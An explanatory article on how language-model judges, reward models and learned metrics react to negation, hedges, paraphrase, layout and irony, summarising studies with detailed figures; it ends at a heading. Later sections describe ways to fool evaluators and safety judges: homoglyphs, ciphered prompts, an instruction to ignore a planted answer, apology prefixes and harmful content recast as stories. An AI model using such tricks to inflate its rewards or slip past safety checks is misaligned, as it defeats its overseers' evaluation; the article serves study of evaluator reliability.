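# How Small Wording Changes, Negation and Irony Mislead Language Models Used as Evaluators

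## What is a model-based evaluator, and which wording changes should alter its verdict?

A model-based evaluator is a machine-learning model that assesses text, usually text that another model wrote. The most common kind today is the large language model (LLM) judge, called simply a judge here. It receives one or two pieces of text and an instruction on what to decide, and returns a verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) established the practice at scale in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) say it spread because human grading is good but slow and expensive. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented production systems that now rely on it.

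### Three formats for a verdict

In the score format, the judge sees a single response and returns a number. A typical prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has the judge write out its reasoning and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Some prompts add a reference answer for comparison.

In the choice format, the judge sees two responses to the same request and picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the judge as a function that takes an instruction *i* and a pair of responses (*r*ₘ, *r*ₙ) and returns either *m* or *n*. This format avoids the need to define what a score of 7 means, but the verdict doesn't show whether either response was good.

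The yes/no format splits quality into written criteria, called rubric items, and the judge checks the response against them. HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark, works this way. The judge receives its grading prompt, reproduced in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), once per criterion and fills in a short explanation and a true-or-false field named "criteria_met". If an item contains several requirements, all of them must hold for the judge to answer "true". Other rubrics allow a third label. For example, the judges in Han and Kim (2026), *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, could answer met, violated or not applicable.

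A "true" in that field means only that the response fits the criterion, and some criteria describe faults. In one worked example in the HealthBench prompt, a reply correctly tells a user that smoking is bad, but the criterion describes a failure, so the right label is "false". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, explains in detail that "true" on a negative criterion means the fault is present and the response loses points. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, the judge also sees the points attached to each item, so a minus sign marks the faults. These details all help the judge identify polarity, which is whether a statement or criterion affirms something or negates it. A judge that mistakes a criterion's polarity can return the wrong label even when it fully understands the response.

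### Reward models and learned metrics

A reward model is a more specialised evaluator. It takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and produces a numerical score, RM(*x*, *y*) (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025, *reWordBench*). Developers train it either on scored responses, by minimising the squared error between its scores and the given ones, or on pairs in which one response was preferred, by widening the gap between the preferred response's score and the other's. A standard reward model gets no written criterion, so its scores reflect whatever the training data favoured, including incidental features such as length.

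Learned metrics are older and narrower. BLEURT (Sellam et al., 2020) measures how similar a candidate sentence is to a reference sentence, so it can't be used without a reference. A pre-trained language model turns the two sentences into a single vector, and a linear layer turns that vector into a quality score (*Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English*, 2020). Earlier metrics counted overlapping words by hand-written rules and could not credit a good paraphrase, a problem BLEURT was meant to fix.

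Benchmarks use these evaluators' scores to rank models, moderation systems use them to label content safe or unsafe, and developers use them to train models. In one baseline in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded each response on a rating scale, and a linear mapping converted the grade into the reward used to train the model. An evaluator's errors are worse than noise in this setting, because training pushes a model towards whatever scores well. If the evaluator overlooks a missing "not", the reward does not discourage the model from dropping it.

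### Two places where the wording can vary

Someone can reword the evaluated text or the judge's instructions. The effects need separate treatment because only rewording the evaluated text can change its quality.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gives a clear example of reworded instructions. One version reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." The other reads "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO." Both are followed by exactly the same statement, byte for byte, so the verdict should be the same. If the instruction instead read "Is this statement inaccurate?", the correct label for a true statement would change from YES to NO. It is easy to reverse the question this way by mistake. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* contained a factuality template with inverted polarity, which inflated the measured disagreement of every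 judge, and the team withdrew that version after review.

Rubric items count as instructions, and a negated item does not always mean the opposite of an affirmative one. One item in a pair from Han and Kim requires a counsellor to close with a summary, and the other reads "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The two negatives in the second item cancel, so both items should get the same verdict.

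### One reply, five edits

Suppose a customer asks about a refund, the shop's records show that the money went out on Monday, and a support bot replies, "The refund has been sent." A judge might grade that reply for accuracy (whether it agrees with the records), certainty (whether it is exactly as certain as the records justify) or tone (whether it is polite). The original reply passes on all three. The table shows how each correct verdict should change, if at all, after an edit.

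| Edit | Edited reply | Accuracy | Certainty | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | The refund has been dispatched. | same | same | same |
| Layout | The same words, indented after a blank line | same | same | same |
| Negation | The refund has not been sent. | changes | changes | same |
| Added hedge | The refund may have been sent. | same, on a narrow reading | changes | same |
| Sarcastic rewrite | Oh sure, the refund has *definitely* been sent. | changes | changes | changes |

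A meaning-preserving edit leaves the correct verdict unchanged, and a meaning-changing edit alters it. Synonyms need care. If a refund has been sent, "dispatched" is a safe word for it, but "processed" is not, because a processed refund may still be in a queue. Layout changes are easier to keep harmless. Dev and colleagues restrict them to blank lines, extra spaces and indentation, and expect the score to stay exactly the same.

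The negated version adds one short word and reverses the fact. It and the original form a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in the feature under test.

The hedge is harder to classify. "May have been sent" does not contradict the records, so a judge that checks only for false statements should accept it. But it expresses less certainty than the shop's records support, and a customer who wanted a plain answer doesn't get one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, first listed added hedges among their harmless edits, then removed them because a hedge changes how strongly a sentence commits to its claim. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence, so the strength of that commitment was what the judge had to evaluate.

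Verbal irony is saying one thing while meaning another, often the opposite. Sarcasm is verbal irony aimed at a target, usually to mock or criticise. The literal meaning of the sarcastic rewrite is still that the refund went out, but the intended meaning is that it did not. A literal reader would therefore pass it on accuracy. But sarcasm does not always reverse the facts. "The refund has been sent. Do try to contain your excitement." is rude but accurate, so it should fail on tone and pass on accuracy.

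Whether an edit should change the verdict therefore depends on the criterion. Chen and colleagues give the example of a more formal rewrite, which doesn't change the correct verdict when the criterion is whether a claim is well calibrated, but does when the criterion is tone. They add that the size of an edit is no guide, since changing two words can reverse the correct verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it the same. Counting changed characters is therefore not enough to classify edits, and someone has to decide what the correct verdict is before and after each one.

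### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues turn this into two quantities. Write J(*x*, *c*) for the verdict that a judge returns on text *x* under criterion *c*, and *y*\*(*x*, *c*) for the correct verdict. An edit *T* turns *x* into *T*(*x*). It is meaning-preserving if *y*\*(*T*(*x*), *c*) = *y*\*(*x*, *c*), and meaning-changing if the two differ. With the criterion held fixed:

S = Pr[ J(*T*(*x*)) = J(*x*) ], over meaning-preserving edits

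R = Pr[ J(*T*(*x*)) ≠ J(*x*) ], over meaning-changing edits

Invariance (S) is the share of meaning-preserving edits after which the judge keeps its verdict. Sensitivity (R) is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict. A flip is any change of verdict between two versions of the same item. A good judge flips often on meaning-changing edits and hardly ever on meaning-preserving ones. For example, a judge that keeps its verdict on 94 of 100 meaning-preserving edits and flips on 30 of 100 meaning-changing edits has an S of 0.94 and an R of 0.30.

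R and S count any change in verdict, whatever its size or direction. R gives full credit to a judge that raises a reply's score from 7 to 8 after a negation, even if the new score is wrong. On a ten-point scale, S counts a drop from 7 to 6 as a failure when the only edit was a blank line. Verdicts also vary at random. Self-agreement is how often a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, and it is rarely perfect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that five judges labelling content SAFE or UNSAFE changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of their verdicts when the prompt stayed the same, even at the setting meant to suppress randomness. This noise lowers S and, in a judge that misses most real changes, inflates R.

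A judge can do well on one quantity and badly on the other. The four combinations below follow Chen and colleagues' scheme, with the refund reply as the example and accuracy as the criterion.

| | R high | R low |
|---|---|---|
| **S high** | Valid: accepts "dispatched", rejects "has not been sent" | Insensitive: accepts both |
| **S low** | Unstable: rejects "has not been sent", but may reject "dispatched" as well | Invalid: a blank line changes the verdict and a "not" leaves it alone |

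A program that answers "accurate" to everything scores S = 1 and R = 0, and one that switches its answer after any edit scores S = 0 and R = 1. Neither takes the reply's meaning into account, and a plain average would give both 0.5, which is one reason to report S and R separately. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination in between is possible. Suppose a judge keeps its verdict with probability *s* on harmless edits and switches with probability *r* on meaning-changing ones. No edit belongs to both groups, so the choice of *s* puts no limit on *r*. A judge's stability under rewording is therefore no evidence about its sensitivity to changes in meaning. The seven judges they measured fell in the insensitive cell, with S averaging 0.945 and R 0.319.

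### Why agreement with human raters shows neither

The usual way to validate a judge is to run it on texts that people have already rated and count how often the verdicts match. This covers only one version of each text under one wording of the instructions, so it can't measure S or R, which both require comparing two versions.

An evaluator can have high agreement with people and still have a very poor value of either. Suppose people have checked 100 refund replies and found 90 accurate. A program that always answers "accurate" agrees with them 90% of the time, but its R is 0. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two raters would reach by chance, does detect this particular failure. It is defined as κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Both are 0.9 here, so kappa is 0.

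For real judges, kappa is much lower than raw agreement. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges and found that "85% agreement" on MT-Bench, whose human votes are a standard yardstick for judges, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement probably does not explain the whole gap. It would have to be about 71%, which is high for a choice between two answers, and the raw figure leaves out the comparisons that people called a tie.

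However, S cannot be calculated from kappa. Out of 100 items, a yes/no judge might be right on items 1 to 80 under one wording of its instructions and on items 21 to 100 under an equivalent wording. Its agreement with the human labels is 80% both times, because the 20 verdicts that became wrong are offset by the 20 that became right. Yet 40 verdicts have flipped, so S for that rewording is 0.60. Bellibatlu and colleagues make the general point that a judge can track human ratings well on average while flipping on single items.

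Good agreement with people also doesn't show that a judge responded to meaning. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. These predictors reproduced 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, where guessing would give 50%. People may partly vote for length, or better answers may just tend to have different surface features; Chen and colleagues say that they cannot separate the two explanations. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that the human ratings may themselves be poor measurements of quality. In that case, a judge could match them closely by repeating the raters' mistakes.

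## Do judges notice when a small edit changes what a text says?

Learned metrics had this problem before language models were used as judges. Inserting a "not" into a sentence barely lowered its score. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, trace this to BERT, the language model inside BLEURT and several related metrics. Ettinger had shown in 2020 that BERT completed sentences such as "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with the same word, and this fault carried over to metrics that use BERT to compare sentences. BLEURT-20, a later version of BLEURT, gave 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1 to a sentence that paraphrased its reference but also negated it.

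Anschütz and colleagues tried to fix this with training data. Their dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 sentence pairs. Half match a sentence with its negation and are labeled 0, and the other half match a sentence with a paraphrase and are labeled 1. Most of the negations come from false versions of Wikipedia claims. A rule-based program made others from online reviews by adding or deleting a negation, for example by changing "I will be there" to "I won't be there". The labels don't reflect how much a negation changes the meaning. The program also changes "I'm very hungry" to "I'm not very hungry", which falls short of the opposite but is still labeled 0.

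They mixed these pairs with human-rated translations, so that the metric would still detect other errors, and trained a very small version of BLEURT on the mixture. On DEMETR, a benchmark of deliberately damaged translations, negation had an effect of 0.93 on the resulting metric, NegBLEURT, against 0.15 on BLEURT-20. The two metrics have different ranges, however. An unrelated translation has an effect of 1.64 on NegBLEURT and 0.81 on BLEURT-20, so negation had over half of that effect on the new metric and under a fifth on the old one. The training did not help with replaced numbers, which can falsify a sentence just as thoroughly and had an effect of only 0.09 on NegBLEURT and 0.05 on BLEURT-20.

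Automatic essay scorers of the same period missed much bigger changes. Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, altered up to a quarter of a student's essay. Human raters took off three or four points on a ten-point scale, while the five scorers took off two at most and sometimes added one. The edits were too heavy to reveal much about single-word changes, but the results show that the scorers were insensitive to content despite their high agreement with human graders.

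### Directional tests on GPT-3.5

Unlike these metrics, a language-model judge can be told in its prompt what to look for. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether judges use that guidance. They had GPT-4 damage 1,000 texts (summaries, paraphrases and descriptions of tables) in 18 ways each. Each kind of damage targets one criterion, such as grammar or coherence. The judge's score on that criterion should fall (a directional test), and its scores on unrelated criteria should not change (an invariance test). Forty human annotators checked a sample to confirm which criteria each edit should affect.

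Most of the published results are for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On non-contradiction, the criterion that a text must not conflict with its source, swapped entities lowered the average score by 2.91 points, conflicting facts by 3.68, and negation by 0.61. In the worked example, a summary of a chat about tablets ends with Josh planning to call Brian after work. The negated version directly contradicts the chat by saying that he "will not call Brian".

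Some of the difference between these drops is reasonable because the negation edit changes less of the text. In the same example, it changes only the last of the summary's three sentences, whereas the conflicting-fact edit rewrites all three and the entity edit changes a detail in each. But spelling mistakes, which don't contradict the source, lowered the non-contradiction score by 1.22, twice as much as negation did. GPT-3.5 was reacting more to visible errors than to conflict with the source.

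Like negation, deleting a sentence had a weak effect, lowering the score for informativeness by only 0.11. Hu and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the directional tests but worse on the invariance tests, so its greater sensitivity came with more false alarms. Prometheus, a smaller open model trained specifically to grade, did worst on both.

### Negated facts in the FBI checklist

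*Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader test called FBI. GPT-4-Turbo answered 500 prompts and then wrote altered versions of its answers, and graduate students checked the alterations by hand. Of the 2,400 altered answers, which span 22 categories, 516 are harmless rewrites and 1,884 contain an error that should lower the score.

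On average, evaluators missed more than half of the errors. GPT-4-Turbo did slightly better with its best prompt for scoring a single answer, missing 48% (904 of 1,884, summed from the published counts). It missed 25% of reasoning errors, such as wrong sums, and 54% of factual errors.

One of the factual categories, "opposite fact", consists of 91 answers altered to negate a fact, for instance by changing "will have" to "won't have". The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo handled them under ten prompts. In the score format, a miss means the altered answer did not score lower than the original. In the choice format, the judge compared the two answers twice, once in each order, and a miss means it failed to pick the original at least once. The last column covers the harmless rewrites, where the judge should treat both versions as equal.

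| Format and prompt | Negated facts missed | Harmless rewrites treated as equal |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 57% | 83% |
| Score with explanation | 46% | 71% |
| Score with rubric | 65% | 96% |
| Score on one named quality | 65% | 96% |
| Score on one named quality, with rubric | 69% | 97% |
| Choice only | 40% | 93% |
| Choice with explanation | 57% | 74% |
| Choice with rules | 65% | 74% |
| Choice on one named quality | 33% | 71% |
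| Choice on one named quality, with rules | 27% | 72% |

Among the score prompts, detailed guidance made the judge more consistent but less sensitive to changes in meaning. Compared with a plain request for a score and an explanation, a rubric raised the share of harmless rewrites that kept the same score from 71% to 96%, but the number of negated facts that lowered the score fell from 48 to 32. Someone who tested only for stability would have chosen the rubric. The rubric prompts also used a three-point scale, which leaves little room for a small deduction. Widening it to five points improved detection slightly.

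A judge can report an error without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo read the judge's explanations wherever the score had not dropped. When the prompt named one quality to assess, 23 of the 59 explanations for unpenalized negations reported a mistake. With the plain explanation prompt, only 6 of 42 did, so the judge seems to have overlooked most of those negations.

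In the choice format, GPT-4-Turbo never preferred the negated answer in both orders. With the explanation prompt, it called the two answers equally good only 3 times, and in 48 cases its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Counting these 48 cases as misses is fair, because a judge that depends on the order isn't useful, but that doesn't mean the model overlooked the "not" in all of them.

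The judge scored negated answers lower when it had the original answer as a reference. None of the 91 then received a perfect 10, and 76 scored below 8. This test is laxer, since any score below 10 counts as a catch and 37% of harmless rewrites also scored below 10. Still, a score below 8 is more than a token deduction. A weaker judge often missed the negation even with a reference. Prometheus 2, the successor of the grading model above, gave full marks to 37 of the 91 with a general rubric and to 52 with a specific one.

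Without a reference, other models did worse than GPT-4-Turbo. When asked for a score with an explanation, Gemini 1.5 Pro missed 59 of the 91 negated facts and Claude 3 Opus missed 74. Llama 3 70B missed 74 of the 84 for which the study records a result. Some of these misses may reflect gaps in knowledge, because a judge without a reference has to know a fact to notice that it has been negated. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their miss rates are not estimates for current judges.

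Removed facts were even harder to detect. When an altered answer left out something essential, GPT-4-Turbo gave it the same or a higher score in 94% of cases with the score-only prompt and in 99% with a rubric.

### Covering more and committing harder

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues published the most direct measurement of this. They distinguish two kinds of edit that can take a scientific claim further than its evidence. A scope edit makes the claim cover more situations, while a strength edit makes a stronger claim about the same situations.

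Suppose that a trial in one river basin gave promising but uncertain results. This version of their own example shows both edits:

- Supported by the evidence: "The method may improve forecasts in this basin."
- Wider scope: "The method may improve forecasts in all basins."
- Greater strength: "The method improves forecasts in this basin."

The second sentence is still tentative but covers places that nobody studied. The third presents a possibility as a fact, though it still concerns one basin. Earlier work noticed both effects but combined them into a single measure of overstatement. Chen and colleagues suspected that judges would handle the two differently, and committed in advance to consider the idea refuted if sensitivity differed by less than 0.10.

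They used four types of scope edit and three types of strength edit. One model wrote the edits, a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same, and three people independently decided which sentence in each pair, if either, claimed too much. This left 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that preserved it.

Each judge gave a grade, and the researchers turned grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off above which a sentence passed and below which it failed. They set a separate cut-off for each judge so that the judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the meaning-preserving edits. Otherwise, a judge that changed its verdict after every kind of edit would have looked sensitive to changes in meaning.

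### Seven judges, seven kinds of edit

With those cut-offs, the average is 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R. The judges changed their verdict after only about one in eighteen harmless edits, which is desirable, but they changed it after fewer than one in three edits that made a sound claim overreach. The scores behind these averages vary widely.

| Judge | S | R | R, scope edits | R, strength edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
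| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash tie for the highest invariance, so a stability test would rank them first, but they have the lowest sensitivity. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven judges, still missed more than 40% of overclaims.

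The type of edit mattered as well. The next table gives the share of verdicts that changed, averaged over the seven judges.

| Edit | What changes | Confirmed items | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some" becomes "all" | 31 | 0.445 |
| New domain | the claim extends to a neighbouring field | 25 | 0.445 |
| Removed condition | the circumstances of the finding disappear | 33 | 0.379 |
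| Tense or modality | one observation becomes a standing property | 26 | 0.358 |
| Wider population | the claim covers more people or things | 34 | 0.299 |
| Added intensifier | "substantially" or "consistently" appears | 49 | 0.235 |
| Removed hedge | "may" disappears | 48 | 0.210 |
| Clause order (harmless) | the same clauses in another order | 22 | 0.084 |
| More formal wording (harmless) | the same claim in textbook style | 54 | 0.053 |
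| Layout (harmless) | lists, bold type or headings | 20 | 0.029 |

Judges noticed a stronger quantifier more than twice as often as a removed hedge. Averaged by group, sensitivity was 0.383 for scope edits and 0.262 for strength edits. The gap of 0.121 exceeds the 0.10 threshold, and resampling the underlying sentences gave a range of 0.052 to 0.189. The gap is positive for all seven judges, although it is a negligible 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout.

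Scope and strength edits differ less cleanly than their averages suggest. Judges caught the removal of a condition, which is a strength edit, more often than two of the four scope edits. The division into scope and strength explains 40% of the variation between edit types, while a different grouping that Chen and colleagues tried only after seeing the results explains 50%. That grouping separates edits to explicit markers of coverage from edits to words of degree and possibility, such as "may" and "substantially". The finding that judges often miss edits to those words seems better established than the theory about why the words belong together.

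Length could also affect the gap, because scope edits usually lengthen a sentence and strength edits usually shorten it. The median change in length was about 5% for both kinds of edit. Judges gave slightly better grades to longer sentences, which should make an overreaching scope edit harder to catch, so Chen and colleagues treat the gap of 0.121 as a lower bound. However, the gap was 0.149 among edits that lengthened the sentence and 0.073 among edits that shortened it. It stayed positive for six of the seven judges in both groups, but its size clearly depends on which edits are compared.

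The study's checks on its own edits point the same way. The model that checked the edits was also asked whether the new sentence claimed more than the old one, and it answered yes for 24.1% of 957 scope edits and 8.8% of 794 strength edits. No person had confirmed the direction of those pairs, so some of the edits may not have changed the claim. In an earlier version of the procedure, the checking model could reject edits, and it rejected all 12 strength edits it was given. Each time, it wrote that the wording had changed but that the change did not matter. If the researchers had kept that filter, their test would have included only strength edits that a model already recognized as changing the claim.

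### How far the result reaches

All seven judges are small or cheap models. People do use such models as judges, because grading thousands of answers with a top model is expensive, so the result matters in practice, but it doesn't show how a top model would do. Sensitivity varies sixfold within this group, and a better judge might well score above 0.561. Chen and colleagues say the low average isn't due to weak judges, but the table includes no strong model, so it can't establish that.

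Coarse grading may also cause some misses, because a judge can lower its grade after an edit and still stay on the same side of the cut-off. The way GLM-4.7 Flash distributed its grades left only two usable cut-offs, which may partly explain its low score. But coarseness can't explain the whole pattern, since Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both had nine usable cut-offs and their sensitivities still differed, at 0.561 and 0.245. The researchers planned to repeat the test with a finer verdict scale, which would help settle the question, but had not yet done so.

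Random variation has the opposite effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time, even at the setting meant to suppress randomness, so some of its apparent sensitivity could be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain much of it, because the same randomness was present when the model graded the harmless edits, and only 8% of those verdicts flipped.

The human annotators also had an easier task than the judges. They saw the two sentences side by side and decided which one went too far, whereas R compares grades given to each sentence separately. A person who saw only "The method improves forecasts in this basin" might accept it too. Without a human score on the judges' version of the task, we can only compare 0.319 with a perfect score. The FBI results suggest that comparing texts directly can help. When the prompt named one quality, GPT-4-Turbo missed 65%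 of negated facts in the score format and 33% in the choice format. But under the plain explanation prompt, the choice format did worse.

The study also covers only one criterion, and its edited sentences are all in English. The paper lists four domains but doesn't report results for each one. Some edit types have only about 25 sentences, too few for the order of neighbouring rows in the table to be reliable.

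Most important for negation, all seven edits strengthen a claim rather than reverse it. Changing "may improve" to "improves" keeps the claim's direction, and a reader could reasonably call it a minor fault. A judge that ignores a lost "may" could still catch an added "not", so the R of 0.319 can't be used as a detection rate for reversals. The rates for plain negation above come from the 2024 studies, which tested older models.

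Chen and colleagues accept that a judge with low sensitivity to how strongly a claim is worded may work well for tasks that don't depend on it, such as grading politeness. But it is a poor choice for checking medical or scientific summaries, where changing "may reduce" to "reduces" can change the finding.

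## Do judges hold steady when only the style of the graded text changes?

The seven judges that missed most overclaims kept their verdicts after about 95% of harmless edits. This figure slightly overstates their consistency, because the cut-offs favoured stability and the edits were mild. Other researchers, who changed style more freely, found that an evaluator can be almost unaffected by one kind of edit and react strongly to another.

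### Reworded pairs in reWordBench

reWordBench starts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Each RewardBench item has a prompt, a response that should win and a response that should lose. A reward model gets the item right if it scores the winner higher, so guessing would give 50%, and leading models reach 95%. Wu and colleagues altered these items in 28 ways and measured accuracy again.

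Nine of the alterations come from fixed templates. Some put ten quotation marks on each side of a text, add spaces around punctuation, or append empty phrases such as "and true is true". Others change only the prompt, for instance by writing it in a simple cipher. Another ten imitate noise that a reward model might encounter in practice. Llama 3 70B paraphrases the prompt and both responses, a translation program translates them into Spanish and back five times, and other programs insert typos or replace letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. The rest target particular subjects, such as code and mathematics.

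Wu and colleagues compare rankings rather than raw scores because most edits change a response's quality at least slightly. Adding ten quotation marks to a response doesn't change its meaning but makes it uglier, so a slightly lower score would be fair. If both responses get the quotation marks, the one that won before should still win. Comparing rankings makes the test lenient. Some edits barely affected the rankings but still changed the scores drastically, which matters to developers who train a model on those scores.

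The table shows the share of pairs that three of the ten tested models ranked correctly before and after an edit. The first two are ordinary reward models that score each response. Skywork-Critic is a language model that reads both responses and picks one. The starting values differ between rows because some edits apply to only part of the benchmark.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B | InternLM2 20B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
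|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.95 → 0.95 |
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.89 → 0.89 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Empty phrases appended | 0.92 → 0.85 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.93 → 0.92 |
| Typos from neighbouring keys | 0.91 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.90 |
| Paraphrase | 0.91 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.80 | 0.92 → 0.82 |
| Into Spanish and back | 0.90 → 0.75 | 0.88 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.79 |
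| Identical-looking letters | 0.90 → 0.59 | 0.88 → 0.53 | 0.92 → 0.59 |
| Winning response quoted before the prompt | 0.91 → 0.82 | 0.92 → 0.83 | 0.95 → 0.81 |
| Prompt in a 13-letter shift cipher | 0.91 → 0.66 | 0.92 → 0.68 | 0.95 → 0.86 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 0.95 → 0.73 | 0.94 → 0.95 | 0.97 → 0.83 |

Skywork-Reward picked the better response about nine times in ten before paraphrasing and three times in four afterwards, so at least 16 of every 100 rankings must have flipped. The real number is probably higher, because pairs that the model first got wrong and then got right offset part of the drop in accuracy.

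The effects of template edits range from harmless to severe. Quotation marks made almost no difference. When the prompt opened with a copy of the winning response and an instruction to ignore it, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, another reward model, fell from 0.87 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. GRM-Llama3-8B fell further, from 0.92 to 0.19, on prompts written in a cipher that shifts each letter two places.

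However, the cipher results provide little evidence about style. A model that can't decode the prompt can't check the responses against it. The paper's template for the two-letter cipher also wrongly gives the shift as 13 letters.

The swapped answer formats are better evidence that reward models score wording. In RewardBench's mathematics items, the winning response always puts its final answer in a box and the losing response always puts it under an "Answer" heading. Wu and colleagues exchanged the two layouts and left the mathematics alone. Skywork-Reward lost more than 20 points, so part of its original accuracy came from recognising the box. InternLM2 lost nothing, which shows that a reward model need not depend on the layout. (Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike, which made its drops smaller.)

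It is less clear how much of the drop after paraphrasing comes from errors by the models. Wu and colleagues checked a small sample by hand and found the paraphrases reasonable, but they don't guarantee that every paraphrase kept its meaning. A paraphrase can also fix the clumsy sentence that made a response lose, and then the ranking should change.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, give an idea of how often this kind of edit goes wrong. They studied moderation classifiers, which label comments safe or unsafe, by having GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the comments. When they read 300 paraphrases of harmful comments, 19 of 200 from one collection and 16 of 100 from Reddit had become harmless, so a changed label is correct for those. But OpenAI's moderation classifier stopped flagging 65% of the Reddit comments it had flagged before, far more than a 16% error rate in the paraphrases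 would explain. These rates don't carry over to reWordBench, because a model may soften insults more than it softens an answer about dolphins.

### An apology in front of a harmful response

Style can affect judgments of safety for an extra reason. Models usually refuse dangerous requests with an apology, so apologies and safe responses tend to occur together. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether 11 judges, released in late 2023 and 2024, treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. It used 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm and three other kinds of harm.

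In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the response supplies them. The apologetic copy adds the sentence "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." before the same tweets. In the first test, each judge compared a response with its apologetic copy and could choose either one or call a tie. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count a tie as correct because the harmful content is the same. They report a net win rate, the share of comparisons the apologetic copy won minus the share it lost.

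GPT-4 Turbo had the highest net win rate, at 98% (97% in the results table), followed by GPT-4o at 83% and Claude 3 Haiku at 67%. Command R Plus was almost unaffected at −2%, while the smaller Command R more often chose the version without the apology, at −49%. At 98%, GPT-4 Turbo would nearly always rate a response that began with an apology as safer than an otherwise identical copy without one. This does not mean that an apology reverses 98% of safety verdicts, because judges rarely have to compare responses that are otherwise identical.

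The second test, which is closer to normal use, compared responses from two different models, with the apology added to every response from one of them. The apology raised that model's win rate by 15 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, by 13 with GPT-4o and by 1 with Command R Plus. Under GPT-4 Turbo, a model that had won half of its comparisons would win about 65% of them without being any safer. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two similarly safe models, though most individual verdicts would not change.

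The added sentence states a refusal, and a judge might consider a response that expresses reluctance slightly better than one that doesn't. That would justify some of the preference in the first test, where the two texts are otherwise identical. It is a weaker justification in the second test, where the apology outweighed real differences between responses. Other additions had less effect in the second test. A closing offer of further help changed win rates by at most 2 points, and a made-up source lowered them by up to 8.

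### Harmful content told as a story

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had better evidence of the correct verdicts. They took 100 responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals for all of the lists and stories and for 99% of the news reports.

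The judges were four open models trained to detect harmful content. The main measure was the false negative rate, the share of unsafe responses that a judge labels safe. For the judge that comes with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the rate rose from 0.12 (6 of 50 unsafe responses) to 0.36 (18 of 50) when the responses were rewritten as stories.

ShieldGemma, Google's safety judge, missed half of the unsafe responses in their original form and 70% of them when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12% according to the results table, a difference of only five responses. LLaMA Guard 3 missed no more unsafe responses than before, but it flagged a few more safe ones.

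Accuracy hides much of this effect. The HarmBench judge's accuracy fell by only 0.08 on stories because it became more likely to call any response safe, so it missed more unsafe responses but also raised fewer false alarms. The news style doubled its false negative rate, to 0.24, while bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. A judge that a developer has validated on chat-style responses may therefore behave differently when it grades fiction.

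### Why a 2026 audit found almost no effect of length

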